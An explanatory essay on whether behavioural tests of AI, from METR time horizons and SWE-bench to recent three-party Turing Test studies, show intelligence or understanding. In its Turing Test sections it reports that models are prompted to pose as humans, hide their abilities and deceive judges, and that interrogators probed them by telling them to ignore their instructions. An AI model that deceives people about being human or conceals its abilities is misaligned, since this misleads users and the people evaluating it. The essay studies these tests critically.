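# Whether behavioural tests of AI capability imply intelligence or inner understanding

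## What could a behavioural test show?

People judge AI systems mostly by what the systems do. They set exams and programming tasks, or ask a judge to guess whether a machine wrote a text. These are behavioural tests, which score only a system's outputs, regardless of how the system produced them. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century over whether any such test could establish that a machine is intelligent, or that it understands anything. Forecasters want to use the same tests to estimate when AI might change the economy or society on a very large scale, preferably without having to settle that dispute first.

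Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into the problem in its own hiring. Since early 2024, its team that makes code run faster on AI chips has given applicants a take-home test. Tristan Hume, who built the test, describes it in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Applicants had four hours to reduce the number of clock cycles a program needed on a simulated chip. About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half. In 2025 Hume gave it to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a better solution than almost every applicant. It is fair to say that the model did work that takes skilled people about half a working day, though four hours was the time limit rather than a measured completion time. Hume then made the problem harder and cut the limit to two hours. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, matched the best score any person had reached in that time.

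Someone who hears this story can draw four different conclusions from it:

- The score shows a capability: the model can optimise programs like this one, and would do so again tomorrow.
- The capability shows intelligence.
- The intelligence shows understanding: the model grasps what a memory bottleneck is, say, and why removing one helps.
- The capability will have effects on the world: Anthropic can hand such work to the model, and so can everybody else.

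Conclusions about an AI system's intelligence, understanding and effects each need their own evidence, though they are easily confused. A conclusion about effects starts from the system's capability, so it may not have to depend on whether the system is intelligent or understands anything. If it doesn't, a forecaster can predict the effects without settling either question.

Hume writes that, within the time limit, his team could no longer distinguish the output of its top candidates from the model's. He is referring to their scores. Whether a reader could tell whose code was whose is a separate question. It concerns indistinguishability, the standard behind the Turing Test, and a model can do a task very well while being easy to recognise as a machine.

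### From a score to a capability

A capability is reliable success at a kind of task under stated conditions. Changing the conditions can change the result considerably. Hume gives several results for Claude Opus 4.5 on the optimisation problem, where fewer cycles are better. In a casual session the model got down to 1,790 cycles. After two hours in Anthropic's harness (the software around a model during a test, which supplies its tools and memory and manages its context) it reached 1,579, and after eleven and a half hours 1,487. Anthropic later improved the harness, and the same model reached 1,363. A claim about how well Claude Opus 4.5 does this task therefore has to state the time and the software. Human results need their conditions stated too. When Hume published these figures, the fastest solution by a person with unlimited time was still well ahead of all of them, though Anthropic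 has released newer models since.

Reliability is harder to infer from a score. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, runs each of its test tasks six times per model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single success on a four-hour task is therefore rather weak evidence about how the model will do on another four-hour task, because the first may be one that the model always gets right.

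METR summarises such results as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer, one of the measure's main authors, admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

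What a test result shows also depends on the kind of task the model succeeded at. SWE-bench Verified uses real programming problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader checks whether each proposed fix passes the project's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. About half of the fixes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted into the projects' code, according to a summary by the news site The Decoder, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers' judgements are noisy too. They approved only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and METR reports its scores relative to that baseline. Even so, the benchmark score is good evidence that a model writes code that passes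 the tests and much weaker evidence that it writes code a project would want, and a press release can substitute the second claim for the first without readers noticing.

A behavioural disposition is wider than a capability. It is what a system would do across situations, including untested ones. In Hume's account, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped partway through the two-hour version of the test, "convinced" that memory bandwidth allowed nothing faster. Most people who take the test wrongly reach the same conclusion. After Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets round the limit. The model's disposition includes both stopping when left alone and solving the problem when told that a solution exists, but a score taken when it stopped would have recorded only the first.

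Linguists and psychologists describe a closely related gap using two older terms, competence for an underlying ability and performance for how that ability shows on a particular occasion. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether a child can keep track of what someone else believes. The child hears that Maxi left his chocolate in the blue cupboard and that it ended up in the green one while he was away, and is then asked where Maxi will look. A child may follow the story but answer wrongly because she does not understand how the question is worded, in which case she has the competence despite her poor performance.

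A language model may also pass a test without having the ability being tested. It may give the right answer about Maxi because it tracks his belief, or because the story and its answer were in the training data. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against reading human traits into a model's output too readily. They also warn against the opposite mistake of dismissing an ability because the model does not come by it in a recognisably human way, or holding the model to a standard that people would not meet either. Readers could make either mistake about the bottleneck episode. Concluding from the early stop that the model could not do the problem would be an example of the second, since most people stop there as well.

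### Intelligence, understanding and experience

Hume's test was useful because it predicted how well applicants would do work it didn't cover. One early applicant scored far above everyone else, and soon after Anthropic hired him he found a way round a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. It was safe enough to predict his later work from his score because the abilities involved tend to occur together in people, and employers have long experience of how they do, which nobody has with language models.

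The limited evidence suggests that a model's abilities are related to one another differently from a person's. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. In its note, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Hume found similar unevenness when he tried to replace his test. He first based a new problem on one of the trickier optimisations he had done at work, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved it. He later attributed this to plentiful training data, since engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem. He then wrote puzzles in a tiny and very odd instruction set, inspired by a series of programming games. The model failed at these, and his colleagues could still beat it.

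One could take this to mean that the model has experience where people have intelligence.

That reading is hasty, because people also do better at what they have practised, and one model's failure on one family of puzzles is weak evidence for any general conclusion. On the problem it did solve, Claude Opus 4.5 transposed the whole computation instead of the data, an approach that had not occurred to Hume.

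What a behavioural test could show depends partly on what "intelligence" means. If it means breadth of ability, testing a model on more kinds of task could in principle settle whether the model is intelligent. But outputs alone may never settle the question if intelligence means ability that comes about in the right way. Philosophers disagree on this, and Hume's use of the word "convinced" helps show how.

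A behaviourist holds that being convinced of something is just being disposed to act accordingly. On this view, the model stopped looking for improvements and would have stopped in similar cases, and there is no further fact about whether it was convinced. A behaviourist might object that a two-hour test samples very few of the model's dispositions, but more testing would address that.

Functionalism is the view that a state's causal role makes it mental, whatever the state is made of. That role includes its relations to other inner states as well as to inputs and outputs. On this view, the model was convinced if its measurements of the program, combined with whatever serves as its goal, produced an inner state that ended the search. A functionalist therefore needs to know how the model is organised internally, and the finished code is at best indirect evidence of that.

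Psychologism is the philosopher Ned Block's name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it. On this view, the model's solution was intelligent if the model worked it out, but not if the identical code came whole from a store of ready-made answers, as in the imaginary machine Block used to argue for the view. Hume's grader would have given both the same score. Block's conclusion is compatible with functionalism but not with behaviourism.

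Broad success on behavioural tests also does not by itself establish functional understanding. Functional understanding is an internal organisation that lets a system use a concept correctly across new cases, whether or not the system experiences anything. For example, a programmer who understands memory bandwidth can recognise the limit on an unfamiliar machine, explain why a different data layout would ease it, and notice when it has stopped mattering. A system could do well on many optimisation tasks by using a separate trick for each familiar pattern, without any internal organisation that works across new cases. Success on cases sufficiently unlike the familiar ones, however, is some evidence of functional understanding.

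Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, makes a similar distinction. He contrasts functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, with the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. He thinks current models show a good deal of the functional kind in bounded domains and none of the human kind. His definition of functional understanding is slightly broader than the one above, because a capacity to use information could rest on several kinds of inner organisation, including a large collection of tricks.

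Consciousness here means having experiences at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature or system. It is distinct from functional understanding. An animal in pain is presumably conscious but understands nothing about memory bandwidth, and the definition of functional understanding does not require experience. Lin also states that present models lack phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for this kind of experience, but that claim does not follow from his distinction, and someone could reject it and still accept the distinction.

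Establishing that a model is capable in a test does not establish its behavioural dispositions, its inner organisation or whether it has experience. A model that is capable under test conditions may behave quite differently outside them. Different kinds of inner organisation may produce the same dispositions, and an organisation that performs every function of a concept may or may not come with experience.

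### From a capability to effects on the world

By the time Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants on Hume's test, the winning strategy was to let the model do it. Anthropic still kept hiring engineers. According to Hume, they have plenty to do, but their work has shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems, finding ways to check that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. He says these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The parts of the job that are hard to automate seem to be, at least partly, the parts that are hard to test. If that holds generally, test scores will tend to improve faster than the models' effects on real work.

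METR gives much the same reasons why a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate every job. Its task lengths are based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, and an experienced employee gets more done in eight hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. METR's note on limitations adds that some work is worth automating only when the success rate is 98% or higher, and a time horizon set at 50% success doesn't directly show whether AI is that reliable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, begins by conceding that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear.

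Those are effects on one kind of job. Much of the forecasting literature is about something far larger, which goes by the name of transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and gave two definitions of it. The rough one covers any AI that sets off a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a detailed one, which any of three descriptions would satisfy:

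- AI systems that can do everything human scientists need to do, unaided, to develop some other technology, where people later widely credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI, advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

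Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He also deliberately leaves out the machine's inner life. A system could count as transformative without human-like consciousness or emotions. It could even lack many human abilities if it were strong in a few sufficiently important domains.

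The rough definition describes an effect on the world outside the test, so no test of a model can show that the model is transformative in this sense. A capability threshold, meaning a stated level of task performance such as matching skilled humans, can only be a proxy for that effect. The detailed definition only partly avoids this problem. Its descriptions of AI scientists and of AI-centred technology both refer back to a historic transition, so nobody could confirm them until the transition was under way. Only the description in terms of jobs and wages is a capability threshold that someone could check beforehand, and even then a system might be able to do most paid work for years before employers let it.

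The threshold is an imperfect proxy for the transition. A model might cross it and change little because of law, cost or reluctance to use the model. The transition might also come before any model crosses the threshold, for instance through a sudden advance in one field of science.

It is also unclear how large a change has to be to count as transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) compared four definitions then in circulation and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power but didn't specify which changes are radical. Another covered everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution is more specific, but they point out that it is still unclear what a comparable change would look like.

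They responded by splitting the term into three levels. On their account, all transformative change is practically irreversible, but it varies in how broad and how extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign of it would be a general rise in productivity. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to this last level, so when two people predict "transformative AI" by some date, one may expect a change like electricity and the other a change like the industrial revolution.

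Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define all three levels by a technology's potential to bring about the change, whereas Karnofsky's rough definition requires the change to happen. Their standard is easier to apply in advance and shifts the definition somewhat from effects towards capabilities, but a gap between the two remains. They give the example of mass surveillance, which they judged already possible for anyone with enough money. They thought that whether it happened would depend more on politics than on technology.

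## What does the Turing Test measure, and have machines passed it?

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural test of a machine in 1950. A judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person, and has to say which is the person. Language models have recently started to win at this test, but people disagree about what that shows, partly because they disagree about what Turing meant.

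### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. They type their answers to the interrogator's questions so that their voices don't help identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although this won't help much because the man can also claim to be the woman.

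Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, so the interrogator chooses between a machine and a human being. Some commentators think he wanted the machine to pose as a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, finds that unlikely because Turing later spoke of the machine pretending to be a man or imitating a brain. On Copeland's reading, the machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does in the game between the man and the woman.

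Turing wanted this game to replace the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he found absurd. The new question was closely related and much less ambiguous. Typed conversation also separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, since Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's example questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. In his example, the respondent pauses for 30 seconds before answering the sum and gives an answer that is wrong by 100.

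Turing also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. The computer would need a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, roughly 6,000 times that of the machine then working at Manchester. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular individuals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* both point out that the 70% and the five minutes are part of this prediction only. The test itself has no fixed length, and the machine is judged only by comparison with the man.

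### Three ways to read a pass

On the most ambitious reading, "thinking" means passing the test, so a machine thinks if and only if it passes. On a more modest reading, passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still think. The philosopher James Moor, in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), defended a third reading, on which a pass is inductive evidence that the machine thinks but can be outweighed by later evidence.

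The readings of the Turing Test lead to different conclusions if engineers examine the inside of a machine that has passed and find a mechanism that doesn't look like thinking. Someone who defines thinking as passing the test must still say that the machine thinks. Someone who takes a pass as sufficient for thinking must say the same or give up that principle. Someone who follows Moor in treating a pass as evidence can revise their conclusion.

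Turing did not intend the game as a definition of thinking. He considers the objection that a machine might lose because what it does, though it deserves to count as thinking, is very different from what people do. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and answers only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play well. That answer would make no sense if thinking were the same as success in the game. Copeland adds that Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking and said in 1952 that he was not trying to define thinking.

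The text fits the sufficient-condition reading best, and Copeland leans that way, though he says only that success is "arguably" sufficient. Some of it fits Moor's reading just as well. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points to a passage where Turing compares the game, without its second player, to an oral exam that reveals whether a candidate really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner's verdict is good evidence but can be wrong. All three readings are hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that the original question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion", because someone who strictly believed that could hardly offer a condition for answering yes.

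Many writers, including Ned Block, have called Turing's proposal a behaviourist or operational definition of intelligence. Copeland objects that the text contains no such definition. This seems right, though a behaviourist could still identify thinking with a wider set of dispositions than the game tests. Turing doesn't propose that either. Copeland also thinks the familiar objection that a machine could pass by looking up answers in an impossibly large table works only against a definition, because Turing needed his principle to hold only in the actual world.

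Konigsberg (2026) makes a different complaint in *Beyond Behavior*. He too takes Turing to have offered a sufficient condition, and he objects that if a pass is enough, it cannot matter how the machine produced its answers. He thinks AI research has inherited this attitude through its benchmarks. Turing's defence was that people also have only behaviour to go on when they judge one another. Konigsberg replies that when somebody reports being in pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a nervous system, a body that can be injured, and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. This reply is fair, and it favours Moor's reading, which lets whatever people know about a machine's workings count alongside the conversation.

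### From Goostman to GPT-4.5

No machine had succeeded by the end of Turing's fifty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test competition, were still easy to catch with fairly unsubtle questions. Then in 2014 a program named Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at a competition, and people claimed that it had passed. They based this on Turing's prediction, since 67% of the judges were right, just under his figure of 70%. But the trial was very small, so it was weak evidence of how an average interrogator would do. Other programs had already scored higher at one-off events. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot fooled more than half in 2011. Even a convincing 33% would only have fulfilled Turing's prediction, about thirteen years late.

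Several early studies of language models used a simplified game in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. In one study, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. These numbers are hard to interpret because a judge may be generally too trusting or too suspicious. *Who are you?* cites an earlier test in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, convinced judges 49.7% of the time. Real people in the same test convinced judges only 66% of the time, so GPT-4's score should be compared with that figure rather than with 50%.

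In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to the three-player format. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds with a median length of eight messages.

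Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing Test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The instructions also included some recent news and the rules that human players saw. Some models were also given the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a baseline, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that runs on simple rules. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

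| System | Persona | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | n/a | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This rule tends to favour the machine in small or careless experiments, because they rarely find significant differences. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to guard against this. Judges who were guessing would have picked it as the human half the time, but they did so in 23% of games. The rule is still generous in borderline cases. Llama's 45% win rate among undergraduates counts as a pass only because 108 games were too few to distinguish it from 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona would pass under a stricter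 rule, since its win rate was significantly above chance in both groups.

Calling GPT-4.5's 73% win rate indistinguishability is a little odd. Someone who knew about the result and always picked the witness the judge rejected would have identified the human in 73% of those games. The conversations contained something that separated GPT-4.5 from people, but the judges mostly took it as evidence that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so some real witnesses would regularly beat others. That is a reasonable defence of calling the result a pass, though it changes the standard from being indistinguishable from people to being at least as convincing as they are.

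The 50% mark is also not quite Turing's own comparison, which requires running the game between men and women as well. The 50% mark is probably stricter, since it would be easier only if men playing against truthful women could fool interrogators more than half the time.

### Longer games and other judges

Because five minutes and eight messages allow little questioning, Jones and Bergen ran a further study in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter games, but this did not help them beat the language models.

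Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be a harder setting. There is much less Finnish text to train on, and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. Each judge sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers together. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the instructions for human players and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's.

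Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance the hypothesis that the judges would do better than chance, but the judges did not. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total gives their score of 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few verdicts, even judges who are really right about two-thirds of the time could produce such a result. The judgements after each question are more numerous and also close to chance, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. But the study did not include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether these judges could identify any machine.

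Expert judges might do better. In the San Diego studies, people who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more, were no better at telling the humans from the machines. That is weak evidence about real experts, and Jones and Bergen leave recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to future work. Expertise in the subject of the conversation may matter more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model could reproduce climbers' slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. They also note that other versions of the Turing Test have given different results from Jones and Bergen's.

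### What the judges were judging

Turing imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in 50%. In 19% they just asked whether the witness was human, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style, for example a typo.

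Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions, though Jones and Bergen caution that better interrogators may simply have been more likely to try this. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. Verdicts that a witness was human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. To pass, a model therefore has to avoid showing much of what it can do, so Turing's slow, wrong answer to the sum seems well judged.

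In the transcripts, some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect an AI to be. That expectation was wrong about ELIZA, so its 23% is not clear support for the old worry that people make poor judges because they see minds in very simple programs.

The persona's effect is the best evidence of what the test measures. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. The model was the same both times, so a difference in intelligence cannot explain the difference in win rate. Jones and Bergen think superficial tricks can't fully explain the model's success either, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person, and slang alone won't achieve that. In a preliminary study they tried five prompts on seven language models, and GPT-4.5 and Llama with this persona did best, which suggests that the model matters as well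 as the persona. Still, tricks may be quite effective if both witnesses are making small talk for five minutes.

They interpret the Turing Test as a measure of humanlikeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and differs from their idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can beat real people, who have no particular reason to match the interrogator's ideas. It also means the same machine could pass one year and fail the next because interrogators had learned what to look for.

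The Finnish results fit this interpretation. Judges often relied on language, particularly colloquial Finnish, and were wrong more often than right when they did. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes. Probing for the known limits of language models also seemed to help, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the result depends as much on the judges' skill as on the machine's. They don't think this makes a pass trivial, since people usually have to take part in a community for a long time before they can talk like its members.

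### Objections to the test itself

A machine can pass the Turing Test only by getting the judge to believe, falsely, that it is human. The philosopher Markus Pantsar objects that intelligence is not deception, and proposes that communities, rather than the test, should ascribe intelligence to AI systems. An honest machine would do badly on the test, because the judge could ask whether it was a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this case but does not count it against Turing, who never claimed that everything intelligent would pass.

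That reply saves the inference from a pass to intelligence, but the test still has a practical problem, because a system built to win the game is built to deceive people. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive, and think it useful partly for that reason. Turing's oral exam can test for intelligence without deception, because the examiner knows who the candidate is, and Pantsar's communities would not need deception either. Those communities could still judge machines too generously, and asking many people instead of one judge corrects that only if those people don't share the same mistaken ideas about machines.

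The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that the test probes human quirks. A judge can exploit associations that people pick up merely by living as humans do, so a machine with a different history would fail however intelligent it was. The usual reply is again that Turing did not claim that passing was necessary for intelligence. This is enough to answer the objection about machines that fail, but it is less help in interpreting a pass. If judges decide by quirks, a machine may pass by copying them, and the San Diego games, where typos and ignorance helped machines seem human, suggest that this happens. A defender can say that copying quirks well in an open-ended conversation takes considerable ability. That may be true, but the ability need not extend to mathematics or writing software, and a judge who never asks about those things learns little about how well the machine does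 them.

Typed conversation also leaves out perception and action. In 1991 Stevan Harnad, another cognitive scientist, proposed a Total Turing Test, which by Konigsberg's brief description would require a machine to handle the world through senses and movement as well as words. Turing left the body out deliberately because he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by covering it in artificial skin. Harnad's objection, however, is to leaving out senses such as eyesight, not humanlike skin.

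The evidence is mixed on whether a machine without a body will eventually give itself away when a judge asks about seeing and moving, as a defender of the typed test could argue. The climbers caught the model out on fear and training. But the Finnish judges gained no advantage by looking for evidence of a body in a physical place, and the interrogators in San Diego did poorly when they asked about human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about such experiences that a model can easily imitate the descriptions. If so, a typed test gives an ordinary judge little information about whether a machine can perceive or act, and getting that information would require a test like Harnad's.

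### What a pass shows now

Rapaport thinks it is a mistake to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing Test, because there are only various tests that resemble Turing's. He would rather ask whether any system has consistently passed many of them before many judges. He also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats with a system and either can't tell it from a human or doesn't care to, and "aggressive probing", in which an AI expert tries to expose it. In Rapaport's account, models pass in friendly conversation but fail when an expert can expose them.

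In Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogators were ordinary people, but they knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. So the models have passed a test more demanding than friendly conversation, though less demanding than questioning by an expert. Rapaport's expert also compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of the features that experts count as part of intelligence. Many real people would fall short of that standard. An expert who fails a model on these grounds may be right that it lacks something important, but is no longer testing whether it can be distinguished from an ordinary human.

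Rapaport allows that language models may not be intelligent. He thinks it matters more whether people take them to be, and that Turing meant this when he predicted that the use of words would change. For Rapaport, anyone who accepts the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search is unknowingly a judge in a small Turing Test, because they have treated the summary as equal to an answer from a well-informed person. Whether that was wise depends on whether the summary is correct, and Rapaport says that language models' answers are not trustworthy. Passing the imitation game doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, because the interrogators were choosing the witness who seemed human, and a witness who didn't know the answer often seemed more human.

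## How does a capability threshold differ from the Turing Test?

A capability threshold measures how good a machine's work is, while the Turing Test measures whether a judge can tell that a machine produced it. Work that a strict enough judge can't tell from a human's is evidence of skill, but a machine's work can be skilled without looking human.

### What follows from indistinguishable work

Suppose a machine and some experts do the same task many times, and nobody can tell the machine's work from the experts', however long they look and whatever checks they run. Then the machine is at least as good at the task as those experts, because if its work were worse, somebody could grade everything and identify the machine by its lower marks.

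A program can meet a capability threshold without being able to pass as human. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates the Go program AlphaGo at or above the 99th percentile of skilled humans, and its successor AlphaZero above all of them. AlphaZero would pass any threshold for playing Go well, but it would fail a test of playing like a person, because a judge looking for it among anonymous players could pick the one that no human can beat.

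A machine can also outperform most people overall and still make mistakes that reveal it is a machine. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 made better pictures than most people can draw, although it sometimes put the wrong number of fingers on a hand.

We can't infer skill from indistinguishable work if the judge is weak. Someone who reads two contracts for five minutes may miss the clause that makes one of them unenforceable, so their failure to tell the contracts apart is little evidence of the skill of the person or machine that drafted them. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games were similarly weak tests of what GPT-4.5 can do.

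Even a judge who catches every error needs many examples to tell a machine from an expert. Suppose the expert makes a serious error in 5% of jobs and the machine in 10%. If the judge sees one job from each, attributes the one with an error to the machine, and guesses when both or neither contain one, the judge will identify the machine 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With 100 jobs from each, a judge who picks whichever made more errors will be right about nine times in ten.

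The inference is also limited to what the judge can see. Two finished reports may be equally good even though one took a month and the other a day, or one cost a hundred times as much as the other.

### The two standards compared

| | Turing Test | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is scored | How human the machine seems in conversation | How well the system does a stated task |
| Who judges | An interrogator, often with no special expertise | An automated grader, an expert in the task or an employer |
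| Does superhuman work pass? | Only if the machine hides it | Yes |
| Does deception help? | Yes, since the machine has to pose as a person | Posing as a person doesn't help, but exploiting a flaw in the grading can |
| What a failure means | The judge noticed a difference, possibly one in the machine's favour | The system did not do the task well enough under those conditions |
| What a pass is meant to establish | That the machine thinks, or at least good evidence that it does | That the system can do the task |

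A clear advantage of the Turing Test over most capability tests is that nobody knows the questions in advance. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) points out that developers tune their models to published test sets, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. His "Turing-AGI Test" keeps the unrestricted judge but doesn't require the machine to imitate a human. The judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. Despite its name, this test is a capability threshold, because the computer passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. However, one pass would show ability at only one job, and Ng doesn't specify how many different jobs a machine would have to do to count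 as general.

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, also uses Turing's name for a test of what a system can do in the world. As Morris and colleagues describe it, an AI would get $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. They like that the task is complex and has many steps, but they think the test is rather narrow and could encourage harmful behaviour by rewarding only profit. An AI might also pass by luck if it made one reckless bet.

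### Jobs as the yardstick

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed in 2005 that an "employment test" should replace the Turing Test. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson's examples, taken from an American jobs database, included paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered by asking what they thought "human-level AI" meant, given that humans do all of those jobs.

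*What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) reports that Nilsson later qualified the test so that a machine can pass if it has the potential to automate the jobs, even if employers don't replace anyone. The test therefore measures capability rather than effects on the world.

The fraction of jobs a system can do is still an awkward measure. If a job counts only when the system can do all of it, a system that could do 90% of the tasks in every job, but never the remaining 10%, would score zero, yet its effect on the economy could be very large. For some jobs, it is also unclear what counts as acceptable work. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* sets aside tasks whose value lies partly in a human doing them, such as some kinds of art. If a marriage counsellor's clients want to talk to a person, a machine could give excellent advice and still not provide what they are paying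 for. The two standards are hard to separate in such cases because being human is part of the task.

The best-known threshold of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages for transformative AI is similar, but he requires only that systems can do the work at roughly the cost of human labour, while OpenAI requires them to do it better than people. If nobody could ever tell a machine's work from that of the people now doing it, the machine would equal those people but not outperform them, so it would not meet OpenAI's definition.

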